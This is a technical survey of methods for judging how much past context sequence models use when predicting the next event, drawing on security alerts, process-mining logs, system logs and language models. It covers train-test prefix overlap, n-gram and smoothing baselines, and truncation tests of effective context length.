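Predictions for a second machine are clearer evidence that the network uses more than the last event. The network twice failed to predict the alert that followed a certain WordPress exploit. It predicted the alert correctly the next time with borderline confidence, and later with high confidence. The last event was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the network's state, but it is unclear how far back the relevant information lay. The improvement looks like copying, since the same pair of alerts had already appeared in the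 network's input from that machine.

Testing on different machines also doesn't fully separate memorising from generalising. Shen and colleagues note that most attacks come from automated scripts, which can leave similar sequences on many machines. To find candidates for the case study, they looked for groups of alerts that occurred at similar frequencies on at least 1,000 machines. Some of those machines may well have been in the training data, so the network could have memorised long stretches of the attack.

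### Histories that occur in both training and test data

Researchers have measured this overlap directly in business-process logs. Such a log records many cases, such as support tickets, and each event is a step, or activity, in handling one case. The history before a prediction is the prefix of the case, meaning all its steps so far. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) examined five logs commonly used to test next-activity prediction. They split each log six times, each time putting 80% of the cases in the training set and 20% in the test set. Five of the splits were random, and one was by time, with the most recent cases in the test set.

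In the overlap count, two prefixes counted as identical if they contained the same activities in the same order, regardless of times, staff and other details. With exact timestamps included, almost every prefix would have been unique. The justification given for ignoring such details was earlier research showing that they usually improve accuracy by only a few percentage points.

By this definition, more than 80% of the test prefixes in every log and split also occurred in the training data. In two logs, Helpdesk and MobIS, the share was close to 100%. Abb and colleagues conclude that most of the test predictions are trivial and give little evidence of how a model would do on unseen data.

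Some of these shared histories are short. A case with ten steps yields nine test prefixes, from one step to nine, and the shortest will nearly always recur because cases tend to start in similar ways. The overall share of histories that recur therefore overstates the share for long histories, and breaking it down by prefix length would show by how much.

System logs also contain many repeated sequences. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines two standard collections, from the HDFS file system and a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. In the HDFS logs, 98% of the 575,061 sessions have exactly the same sequence of message types as another session. In the Blue Gene/L logs, 73% of 100-line windows match another window in the same way. Runs of 100 events can therefore be common in one kind of data even though runs of five are nearly unique in another.

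### A lookup table and an accuracy limit

Abb and colleagues built a lookup table to test how well memorising alone could predict the next activity. For each prefix in the training data, the table predicts the activity that most often came next. For a new prefix, the table predicts the activity that most often followed the prefix's last step.

They also calculated an upper limit on accuracy. The same prefix can continue in different ways, and a model that sees only the activities has to give the same answer each time. If a prefix occurs ten times in the test data, followed seven times by one activity and three times by another, the model can get at most seven right. Adding up these maximums over all prefixes gives the limit:

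accuracy limit = Σ_prefixes (count of the most common next activity) / number of test predictions

Prefixes that occur only once in the test data always count as predictable, so the limit is too high when many prefixes are rare. The same effect distorts the uniqueness ratio.

Abb and colleagues compared the table with MPPN, a neural network that also uses details such as times and staff. On Helpdesk and MobIS, the two reached the same accuracy, almost exactly at the limit. On the other logs, MPPN's accuracy was a few percentage points higher. MPPN may generalise better to new prefixes, or its extra information may help it predict which of two continuations follows a given prefix. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and it includes only one neural network, though Abb and colleagues note that other published models reach similar accuracy on the same data.

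Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* with a simpler baseline that uses only the last two activities, or the last one if the pair is new. On many of the logs, this baseline was still almost as accurate as MPPN, so knowing the whole prefix seems to add little there.

On Helpdesk, the accuracy limit is below 80% even though almost every test prefix also occurs in training, because the same prefix can continue in different ways.

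The same calculation can test how much history a network uses. When it uses only the last *k* events instead of the whole prefix, it gives the highest accuracy that any predictor limited to those events could reach on the test data. Suppose half of the test cases are A L T followed by S and half are B L T followed by W. The limit is 50% for one or two events and 100% for three, so a network that gets 90% right must be using the third event back. Sparse training data cannot explain such a result, because the limit depends only on the test data. Rare windows raise the limit, which makes it harder for a network to exceed it by chance. For Tiresias, the calculation with two-event windows might show whether any predictor that sees only two events could reach a precision of 0.82. However, there are so many kinds of alert that rare windows might raise the limit too high for the test to be conclusive.

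### Long context without generalisation

The lookup table of whole prefixes uses the entire history. If the first of thirty steps changes, the table looks up a different entry, or finds none and falls back to the last step. Any test of whether distant events affect the output would therefore show that it depends on a long history, even though only its fallback works on new prefixes. Example leakage is thus a reason to doubt that a model generalises, but not a reason to think that it uses a short window.

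Generalising does not require a long window either. Abb and colleagues give several small examples of prefixes that a good model should handle even though they are new. In one, the training log contains two cases:

A B C D

A B B C D

The new prefix is A B B B C, and the next step should be D. A model that uses only the last step gets this right, because D always follows C.

Another example needs more context. After A and B, three activities C1, C2 and C3 occur in any order, and then D follows. The training log contains five of the six possible orders, all except C1 C3 C2, after which D should come next. In the log, C2 is followed immediately by C1 twice, by C3 twice and by D once, so a model that uses only the last step will get this wrong. A model that uses the last three steps can get it right by checking that all three activities have happened and ignoring their order, which a table of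 exact runs cannot do.

Pfeiffer and colleagues turned examples like these into 18 artificial logs of 10,000 cases each. They split each log by hand so that the feature under test, such as a particular order of activities, never appeared in both parts. In one log, five activities occur in any of 120 orders before the process continues. A small LSTM predicted the steps after this block with 100% accuracy for orders it had never seen. It did equally well on a harder version with nine activities and 1,680 possible orders.

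To predict the first step after the block, the network has to track whether all the activities are finished, or at least how many steps have passed. It therefore used more than the last event, without recalling whole prefixes. This shows that an LSTM can learn such a rule, at least on simple artificial processes.

Results varied across the other logs. Within the block of five, the LSTM got about 52% right on both training and test prefixes, because several next steps are valid and no model can reliably predict which one will come next. The clearest failure was on activities that had never occurred in training. In the simpler version of that test, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89% to 86%, and MPPN's from almost 100% to 84%.

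### How to remove the overlap

Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend splitting real logs by time and then deleting every test prefix that also occurs in training. Splitting by time preserves natural changes in a process, such as a new way of handling cases, but they found that it leaves most of the duplicates in place. Reserving some complete activity sequences for testing does not remove all the duplicates either, because two different sequences can begin with the same steps.

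They also recommend cross-entropy, the average loss, over accuracy. In their example, a model has learned that D and E are about equally likely after some prefix, with E slightly ahead. Its accuracy is 53% when E is the more common outcome and falls to 36% when E becomes half as common, even though its probabilities have not changed and both steps are still possible. Its cross-entropy barely changes, from 0.309 to 0.315.

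Deleting duplicates leaves mostly rare prefixes, so the result no longer estimates how well the model would do in everyday use. Deletion also removes only exact matches. If two prefixes differ in their first step but share the next thirty, both stay in, even though a model that memorised those thirty steps would handle both.

A measure from research on human movement avoids this last problem. In *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*, Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) predict the next place a person or taxi will go. They compare each test journey with every training journey, starting from the most recent location and counting backwards until the two differ. A test journey's overlap from the end is the length of its longest match divided by the length of the journey. They report accuracy for each level of overlap.

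The table shows how often the true next location was among the model's top five guesses, for check-ins in New York and taxi journeys in Porto. The Markov chain uses only the current location.

| Overlap from the end | New York, Markov chain | New York, recurrent network | Porto, Markov chain | Porto, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.230 | 0.191 | 0.286 | 0.391 |
| 20–40% | 0.529 | 0.610 | 0.333 | 0.458 |
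| 40–60% | 0.778 | 0.712 | 0.349 | 0.516 |
| 60–80% | 0.885 | 0.926 | 0.427 | 0.617 |
| 80–100% | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.436 | 0.643 |

Luca and colleagues conclude from results like these that the networks memorise journeys instead of generalising, but the Markov chain, which cannot memorise a journey, also improves with overlap. In New York, it goes from 23% to 99%, just like the network. Journeys with high overlap are probably routine ones, which are easy to predict from the current location alone. They may also be short, since a journey with two locations needs only two matches for an overlap of 100%.

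The network's lead over the Markov chain is more informative. In Porto, it grows from about 10 percentage points at the lowest overlap to 21 at the highest. This would be expected if the network recalled stretches of familiar journeys, but it might simply make better use of context on routine routes. In New York, the lead shows no clear trend. Luca and colleagues recommend that researchers always include a Markov chain and report results for familiar and new journeys separately.

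### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now pay more attention to how they split event logs. *Towards Reproducibility in Predictive Process Mining* (2025), which presents the deep-learning library SPICE, lists data splitting and information leakage among the problems that undermine research in process prediction. But "leakage" often refers to cases that overlap in time, which can give a model information about the test period. Preventing this kind of leakage does not remove identical prefixes.

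Several recent benchmarks address only overlap in cases or time between training and test data. *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a split that Weytjens and De Weerdt designed to prevent overlap in time, but Abb and colleagues had already pointed out that this split does not prevent example leakage. *DIFF-ERO* (2026), which proposes a new way to train process predictors, also separates its training and test data by time. *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (2026), which tests a model on 13 logs, keeps all the events of a case on one side of the split, but different cases on opposite sides can still share a prefix.

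*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) uses the same kind of time-based split but adds a simple baseline that many earlier studies lacked. The baseline predicts whichever activity most often followed the last one. The paper compares it with LSTMs, transformers and language models of up to four billion parameters on seven logs. The language models clearly beat the baseline on only two logs, BPI12 and BPI17. On most of the others, the baseline matched or came close to them using only the last activity.

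Weytjens and Weber also count how often prefixes recur, and their figures for five of the logs show how much this varies. The last column gives the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next activity given the whole prefix. A low value is supposed to mean that the next activity is easy to predict.

| Log | Prefixes | Distinct prefixes | Share of the ten most common | Conditional entropy (bits) |
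|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI12 | 173,498 | 37,060 | 24% | 0.40 |
| BPI15 | 201,243 | 168,344 | 5% | 0.25 |
| BPI17 | 1,100,691 | 246,844 | 14% | 0.32 |
| BPI19 | 914,988 | 40,058 | 59% | 0.75 |
| BPI20, payment requests | 30,153 | 245 | 78% | 0.49 |

Every model did badly on BPI15, even though it has the lowest entropy and so should be the easiest to predict. Weytjens and Weber call it intractable and attribute the difficulty to its 324 kinds of activity. Its entropy is low because most of its prefixes occur only once. Such a prefix has only one recorded continuation, so its entropy is zero however unpredictable the process is. The same effect produced the high ratios in the one-event example. Of BPI15's 201,243 prefixes, 168,344 are distinct, so at least 135,445 (67% of the total) must occur exactly once.

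Weytjens and Weber suggest that future work compare results by prefix length, to see whether trained models gain an advantage over the last-activity baseline as the history grows.

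## Comparing the predictor with models that only count short patterns

Weytjens and Weber's last-activity baseline is the simplest of the n-gram models with a small n, which can use only short patterns. The accuracy of any such model is a lower bound on what short patterns can achieve. Unless a network that reads the whole history exceeds that bound, its accuracy is no evidence that it uses older events. Even then, only the gap above the bound needs another explanation, and it may come from longer history or from better use of the same few events.

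### What the gap contains

Suppose a 3-gram model, which sees the last two events, predicts 60% of alerts correctly, and a recurrent network with the whole history gets 80%. An experimenter can split this gap by training a second network of the same design that receives only the last two events. If the second network gets 72%, then

80 − 60 = (80 − 72) + (72 − 60)

About 8 points of the gap come from older events and 12 from better use of the last two. The network gains those 12 points because, unlike a table of counts, it can generalise across similar windows. Smoothing, a family of methods that make estimates for rare windows more reliable, reduces this part of the gap. Shen and colleagues did not train a second network limited to the last two events, so it is not known how much of Tiresias's lead over its 3-gram baseline comes from each source.

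The best accuracy achievable from short patterns alone lies between a counting model's accuracy and the limit from the previous section. A network whose accuracy also falls in this range may or may not be using older events.

The gap between the network and the baseline is also a net figure, because a network can predict short patterns worse than a table of counts does. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) trained a small transformer, the attention-based design behind most large language models, on artificial text. They generated the text from counts of three-word runs in children's stories, so only the previous two words could help predict the next one. Among word pairs that were equally frequent in training, the network did worse on those with more possible next words, and it gave some probability to words that could never come next. A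 network that benefits from distant events could therefore score no better than the baseline, because its losses on ambiguous short patterns could cancel the gain.

### Windows of up to nine events

*Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing* (Mäntylä, Varela and Hashemi, 2022) compares an n-gram model with an LSTM at nine window lengths on two datasets. The first, from Profilence, a company that runs long tests on devices, contains 100 runs of one automated test of an Android camera app, with 3,783 kinds of event and an average of about 45,000 events per run. The second, the HDFS file-system log, contains 558,223 normal sessions, with only 17 kinds of event and about 19 events per session.

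Both models were trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. They received the same input, the n − 1 events before the one to predict. The table gives their accuracy.

| n | Android, n-gram | Android, LSTM | HDFS, n-gram | HDFS, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.846 |
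| 6 | 0.843 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| 7 | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| 9 | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.900 |

Always guessing the most common event would give an accuracy of 0.476 on the Android logs and 0.154 on HDFS. The n-gram model's measured accuracy on Android peaks at n = 5, where it predicts each event from the four before it, although one passage in the paper gives the peak as n = 4.

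After that peak, the n-gram model's predictions get worse as n increases, because its counts become sparse. Between n = 5 and n = 10, the number of distinct runs in the Android data rose from 253,302 to 561,889, so each had less than half as many examples on average. Mäntylä and colleagues used no smoothing, so the model could not use just the last four events when the full sequence of nine was missing from its training data.

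The choice of baseline therefore matters. At n = 10, the LSTM leads the n-gram model by 5.0 percentage points, but none of that lead can come from longer history, because both models predict from the same nine events. The LSTM leads the best n-gram model by only 1.7 points. Of that lead, 0.5 points appear when both models predict from four events, and the other 1.2 come from giving the LSTM five more.

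On HDFS, the n-gram model is slightly ahead at every length, and both models improve as the length increases. HDFS has so few kinds of event that its nearly 11 million events contain only 28,212 distinct ten-event runs, so most predictions could draw on many examples.

The HDFS figures also show the danger of stopping at a small n. Going from one preceding event to two adds almost nothing, but a third adds 13 points. The likely reason is visible in *anomaly detection log datasets*, a code repository by Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger. The most common normal session ends with twelve events in groups of three:

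26 26 26 23 23 23 30 30 30 21 21 21

Three predictions follow an event 26, and the correct answers are 26, 26 and 23. A model that uses only the previous event always predicts 26 and gets two right. A model that uses the previous two events also gets two right, because 26 26 comes before both of the last two answers. A model that uses three events can get all three right, because the histories then differ. Earlier in the same session, the pair 11 9 occurs three times in a row, and a model needs five events to distinguish the second repeat from the third. An experimenter who tried only n = 2 and n = 3, the lengths in the Tiresias comparison, would have concluded that older events do not help on HDFS.

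Neither model saw more than nine events, which is about half a session in HDFS but a tiny part of the sequence in the Android logs. Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge that their windows may have been too short to show the LSTM's advantages. The LSTM's accuracy on the Android logs was still rising slowly at n = 10, so the study does not establish an effective context length for these logs.

### Building a fair counting baseline

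The number of possible windows grows with their length, which discouraged Shen and colleagues from using longer counting models. Mäntylä and colleagues had the same worry, since their 3,783 kinds of event allow about 14 million pairs. Only 48,511 of those pairs (0.34%) occurred in their data. About 6 × 10^35 runs of ten events are possible, and 561,889 occurred.

In any dataset, each position ends at most one run of a given length, so the number of distinct runs of that length can never exceed the number of events. On an office computer without a graphics processor, training the n-gram model took 3.8 seconds at n = 2 and 7.8 seconds at n = 10. Training the LSTM at n = 5 took almost two hours.

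These Android logs are unusually repetitive because they all come from the same test. Tiresias's data would contain many more distinct runs, but the same limit holds, so an average day of alerts would need at most 131 million entries for each window length. That table is large, but its size doesn't grow exponentially with window length. The main difficulty with long windows is that most of them have too few examples.

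Smoothing deals with this by combining windows of different lengths. Let M be the number of times a window occurs in the training data. One simple scheme gives the window's own counts a weight of M/(M + 1) and the estimate from the next shorter window the remaining 1/(M + 1). In the ten alerts A L T S T S B L T W from the first section, the estimate for S after A L T builds up as follows:

| Window | M | Share followed by S | Calculation | Smoothed probability of S |
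|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| T | 3 | 0.67 | 3/4 × 0.67 + 1/4 × 0.20 | 0.55 |
| L T | 2 | 0.50 | 2/3 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A L T | 1 | 1.00 | 1/2 × 1.00 + 1/2 × 0.52 | 0.76 |

With smoothing, S is still the most likely event after A L T, but it is no longer certain. After B L T, its estimated probability is 0.26 instead of zero. Avoiding zeros matters most when the measure is loss, because a single event with an estimated probability of zero makes the average loss infinite.

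A fair baseline therefore uses smoothing, or at least back-off, and the experimenter chooses the best of several window lengths using data separate from the test set. The baseline should also have the same training data and list of event types as the network. Counting is fast, so trying all these variants takes little computation compared with training one network.

### DeepLog and the limits of log benchmarks

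Results on HDFS from DeepLog, an LSTM that Du and colleagues introduced in 2017, seem to support a different conclusion. DeepLog learns to predict the next event in normal logs and flags a session as anomalous when an event does not fit its predictions. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) reports that DeepLog has an F-score of 0.96 on HDFS. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous sessions that the detector flags).

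According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the DeepLog study's n-gram model scored 0.94 and did best with only one preceding event, while their own n-gram model did best with nine. They consider the two studies' scores broadly similar but say the results conflict on how many preceding events work best.

The results may differ because the tasks score predictions differently. Mäntylä and colleagues scored only the top prediction, while DeepLog accepted an event as normal if it was among the top eight. An n-gram model can list only the events it has seen after a given window. With one preceding event the list is long, but with nine it may contain a single entry, so a normal event that follows a rare run could be missing from the list and trigger a false alarm. A window of nine could therefore be best for predicting the next event but poor for detecting anomalies.

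Anomaly detection also needs little information about order. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined six public log collections, including HDFS. They found that most anomalies have no direct connection with the order of events and that simple techniques can detect them. Their repository includes scores for several such techniques on HDFS, trained on about 1% of the normal sessions. A detector that compares how often each kind of event occurs in a session, ignoring order, has an F-score of 0.956. A detector that uses pairs of events scores 0.854, and one that uses triples scores 0.877.

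The repository's 10-gram detector scores only 0.057 because it flags every session. The fault is probably in how the detector was set up, so the score is not evidence against ten-event patterns. The most common normal session occurs 73,691 times, so a random 1% of the data almost certainly includes it many times, and a working detector would recognise all of that session's ten-event runs.

Unlike short patterns, event counts cover the whole session, so a count-based detector uses every event and discards only their order. Its success on HDFS shows that a detector can work there without using the order of events, but not that a short window is enough.

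The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers split the data. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* measures average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every anomalous session above every normal one. On a random split of HDFS, an LSTM scored 0.999 and logistic regression on event counts scored 0.991. A second split kept all sessions with identical event counts on the same side, so no test session had the same counts as a training session. The LSTM's score fell to 0.627 and logistic regression's to 0.867.

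This suggests that the LSTM's near-perfect score came largely from familiar sessions. The fall is uncertain because the LSTM's score varied widely between the five splits (standard deviation 0.21) and the network trained for at most five passes through the data. The LSTM was also a classifier trained on labelled anomalies, not a next-event predictor like DeepLog.

Le and Zhang warn that choosing training sessions at random can let a detector learn from events that happened after those in the test, which inflates its accuracy. They found a significant effect for detectors trained only on normal logs, a group that includes DeepLog. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) found this effect for supervised detectors but not for four simple unsupervised ones. Their results varied so much between seven datasets that they make no general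 recommendation. A baseline result from HDFS may therefore be weak evidence of how much history another log requires.

### Matching a language model with n-gram rules

The comparisons so far use overall scores, but two models can have the same score while predicting different events. At n = 5 on HDFS, the n-gram model was more accurate than the LSTM in 18,919 test sessions and less accurate in 12,036. Comparing individual predictions is more informative, and *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this for transformers.

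Nguyen used a broader set of counting rules than ordinary n-gram models. A rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and treats each in one of three ways. It can keep the token, so that the training text must match it exactly. It can drop the token, closing the gap as though it had never been there. Or it can marginalise the token, which means that any token may stand in that position. The rule then finds every match in the training text and counts what came next:

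P(next token = t) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern)

Suppose the recent events in the ten-alert example are A N T, where N is an unrelated alert. A question mark in the table stands for any event.

| Treatment of A, N, T | Pattern to find | Matches | Probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep, keep, keep | A N T | none | – |
| drop, drop, keep | T | 3 | 0.67 |
| keep, drop, keep | A T | none | – |
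| keep, marginalise, keep | A ? T | 1 | 1.00 |

Ordinary back-off would keep only T, losing the probe. The rule that marginalises over N keeps the probe and still finds a match. Such rules are therefore a stronger counting baseline than ordinary back-off, especially for noisy sequences.

For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction. One transformer was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, and a larger one was trained on Wikipedia. The test used text that was not in the training data.

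| Available rules, up to seven tokens | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed back-off rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best window length for each prediction | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, with dropping | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, with dropping and marginalising | 78.9% | 67.7% |

No working n-gram model achieves the 79% and 68% in the bottom row, because choosing the best rule requires knowing what the transformer predicted. In the top row, back-off selects a window using only the text and the training counts. About 22 points of the agreement on TinyStories come from the richer set of rules and the freedom to choose among them after seeing the transformer's prediction.

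Nguyen calls the match a description, not an explanation. An explanation would let researchers predict which rule applies and why. In the toy data, for example, suppose a network gives S a probability of 0.70 after A L T because it has stored the probe. A rule that keeps only T gives 0.67, while a rule that keeps all three events gives 1.00. The closest match is therefore the rule that ignores the probe, even though the network depends on it.

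A large enough set of rules can also match the top predictions just because it has so many rules to choose from. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule per word, each predicting that word with certainty, would agree with every top prediction. To show that the real rules do better than this, Nguyen also measured the distance between the rules' probabilities and the transformer's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On TinyStories it fell from 0.47 for the back-off rule to 0.27 for the best rule from the full set. The richer rules are closer to the transformer, but there are still substantial differences in confidence, which agreement on the top prediction doesn't measure.

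How often two predictors agree also depends on how accurate they are. If each is right 70% of the time, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 40% of their predictions, however they work. The TinyStories transformer was right 69.6% of the time, so some of its agreement with the rules reflects only that the text is predictable.

### From short to longer patterns during training

The result of such a comparison also depends on the stage of training. Nguyen found that the transformer's predictions first moved closer to rules of up to four tokens and later away from them, but kept moving closer to rules of six and seven tokens.

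Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for the same pattern in recurrent models. They trained six models of each of three designs: a transformer, the state-space model Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. They trained all three designs on the same text in the same order. The study also included existing transformers with up to 12 billion parameters and covered more than 1,400 saved stages of training in total.

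At each stage, Michaelov and colleagues correlated the log-probability that the model gave to a word with the log-probability from n-gram models with n from 1 to 5. The n-gram models used back-off and counts from the text that each network was trained on. In every design, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with word pairs, and so on up to runs of five words. As the correlation with longer runs rose, the correlation with shorter runs fell, and it fell further in larger models. They connect this with similar results that Karpathy and colleagues reported for recurrent networks in 2016.

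Any network trained only briefly, including an LSTM, may resemble a short n-gram model even if its architecture can use longer histories. If it later beats the n-gram model, the cause could be extra training rather than a change in the sequences or the architecture.

The study also fitted a regression to predict the models' log-probabilities from three variables: the word's frequency, its five-word n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. These explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, when the models had learned little beyond word frequency. The share later dropped but stayed above 50% even in the largest models.

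Grammar, runs of more than five words and subtler similarities in meaning could all contribute to the unexplained part. It need not come from long histories, since each test item was a word in a single sentence and distant text was never available. The explained part doesn't prove that a model counts five-word runs, either. A model that used the whole sentence correctly would also give high probability to words that usually follow the last four, because those words are likely. Correlation with an n-gram model therefore shows how similar two sets of predictions are, but it is much weaker evidence of how many words the network used.

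### Copying from earlier in the same sequence

An n-gram model built from training data also cannot learn from the sequence it is currently predicting. A network can therefore outperform it by copying patterns from earlier in that sequence, even if those patterns are only two events long.

Zucchet and colleagues came across evidence of this in large language models. They compared the 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 on 100,000 passages of 512 tokens. They estimated how rare each context was by counting the other contexts that had a similar internal representation in the larger model. They expected the smaller model to do badly on rare contexts, but for one group of these, its predictions closely matched the larger model's.

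In the examples that Zucchet and colleagues inspected, the last few tokens had appeared earlier in the passage, followed by the same continuation. They then checked how common this was in the whole group.

| | Rare contexts with close agreement | All other contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Last token had occurred earlier in the passage | 74% | 47% |
| It had, and the correct next token had followed it there | 61% | 11.2% |
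| Last two tokens had occurred earlier in the passage | 36% | 11% |
| They had, and the correct next token had followed them there | 33% | 3.4% |

Repetition of the last token is fairly common everywhere, but the groups differ more in how often a token that followed an earlier occurrence is also the correct next token. This was true for about 82% of the repeats in this group, compared with 24% elsewhere (the second row divided by the first). Copying would therefore work unusually well in these contexts.

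The counts show only that copying could have produced the predictions. Some of the examples are Bible verses and tables of national statistics, which exist in many copies, so the models may have memorised them in training. The estimate of rarity does not rule this out. On artificial text with known frequencies, it tracked common contexts well, but its correlation with true frequency was only 0.30 when every distinct context counted equally. To tell copying from memorising, an experimenter would have to change the earlier occurrence and see whether the prediction changes with it.

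A counting baseline can include copying too. The simplest way is to keep a second table that starts empty for each test sequence and counts only the events read so far. After A L T S A L T, this table would predict S. The baseline can combine the two tables the same way smoothing combines windows of different lengths.

A network that beats the ordinary n-gram model but only equals this combined model may rely on just common short patterns and repeats within the sequence. It could still depend on distant events, because the earlier occurrence of a repeated pair may be hundreds of events before the prediction. The Android comparison could not have detected this dependence, because the LSTM's input went back at most nine events.

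## Shortening the history and measuring accuracy and confidence

A counting baseline shows how well short patterns can predict events, but not whether a trained network also uses older events. The most direct way to find out is a truncation test, in which the experimenter gives the network only the recent window and measures how its prediction of the same event changes.

### How the truncation test works

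1. Choose the target events and keep them fixed. Each needs at least as many events before it as the longest window in the test.
2. Give the model only the last *k* events before each target, starting with a small *k*.
3. Record the loss, the accuracy, the confidence and the distance between this output and the output with the full history.
4. Increase *k* and repeat, up to the full history.

Suppose a web server has logged 40 alerts, ending in A, L and T, and the next alert is S. In the invented results below, the model assigns all its probability to S and W.

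| Events seen (*k*) | Probability of S | Prediction | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Distance from full-history output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | W | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | W | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.65 | S | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.78 | S | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.80 | S | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 |

The last column uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

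TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

The prediction becomes correct when the probe, A, enters the window at *k* = 3. Accuracy cannot improve after that, but the loss keeps falling. The model is confidently wrong at first, and its confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.55 when the second event enters the window. An experimenter who tracked only confidence would think the second event had made the prediction worse. The distance measures only how much the output changed, not whether it improved.

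With many targets, the experimenter averages each measure. The effective context length is the shortest window from which the average loss L stays within a chosen tolerance ε of the loss with the full history:

effective context length = min { k : L(j) − L(full) ≤ ε for every j ≥ k }

The effective context length depends on the tolerance ε. A tolerance of 1% in perplexity is about 0.01 nats. Suppose one prediction in a hundred depends on a distant event, which raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.81. The loss on that prediction falls by about 1 nat, but the average loss falls by only about 0.01 nats, so the distant event can lie outside the effective context length. Reporting the loss separately for rare targets, such as S and W, would reveal the event's effect.

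The test needs no training, but it takes more computation than an ordinary evaluation. A recurrent network with the full history makes all its predictions in one pass through the sequence, whereas with a window of 1,000 events it must process 1,000 events for each prediction. For Tiresias, the test would directly measure how many past alerts the predictions depend on, which the uniqueness ratio cannot do.

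### Why comparing short with long sequences misleads

A quicker method is to compare accuracy on sequences that happen to be short with accuracy on sequences that happen to be long. But the two groups have different targets, and one group may simply be easier. Suppose most short sequences come from people trying out attacks by hand, and most long ones from automated scanners that repeat the same few requests. The results might look like this:

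| | 5-event histories | 50-event histories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full history | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the last three events | 58% | 89% |

In the top row, 45 more events of history appear to add 30 percentage points of accuracy. The bottom row shows that the long sequences are still easy to predict when cut to three events, so the other 47 events add only one point. The opposite error can also occur. If the long sequences came from skilled attackers and were harder to predict, accuracy might not rise with length even though the model needed the older events.

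In *Hunting for Insider Threats Using LSTM-based Anomaly Detection*, Villarreal-Vasquez, Modelo-Howard and colleagues trained an LSTM on the activity of PowerShell, a Windows program for running commands, to detect insider attacks. They ran one experiment that compares predictions of different events and another that keeps the predicted event fixed. In the first, they took 100 stretches of the log at each of many lengths, from 2 to 1,000 events, and scored the prediction of the last event. The LSTM stayed accurate as the stretches got longer, while a hidden Markov model got worse.

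The LSTM clearly predicted better, but its steady accuracy does not show that it used the additional events, because a model that used only the last two events would also stay accurate. Each history length also had its own set of targets. With 100 targets per length, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so small differences between lengths could be sampling error.

In the second experiment, Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues took nine events that the detector had flagged as anomalous and lengthened the history before each one. The detector flags an event when it is not among those the model predicts as likely. For one target, the classification changed five times, at history lengths of 549, 551, 587, 619 and 648 events. They regard this as a sign that LSTMs can relate events more than 600 steps apart.

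This is better evidence than the first experiment because the target stays fixed. But a tiny change in probability can reverse the verdict if the event is close to the cut-off, and two reversals only two events apart suggest that this event was. Recording the loss or the distance at each length would show whether the changes were large.

### Effective context length in an LSTM language model

The best-known truncation test comes from *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018). Khandelwal and colleagues trained LSTMs on two collections of text, Wall Street Journal articles (0.9 million training tokens) and Wikipedia articles (2.1 million). They then varied how much preceding text the models received, from 5 to 1,000 tokens, without retraining them.

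Perplexity came within 1% of its full-history value with a window of about 150 tokens for the news articles and 250 for Wikipedia. Perplexity changed with the size of the network, the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) and the number of steps through which training passed errors back. Changing these settings did not affect how perplexity varied with window length.

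These averages combine words whose predictions depend on very different amounts of context. For frequent words (those that occurred at least 800 times in training), tokens more than about 50 back made no difference to the loss. For infrequent words, the network used more than 200 tokens. The last ten tokens were enough for determiners such as "the", while distant text affected the predictions of nouns and verbs. The same study also shuffled and replaced distant words to test what information the network used from them.

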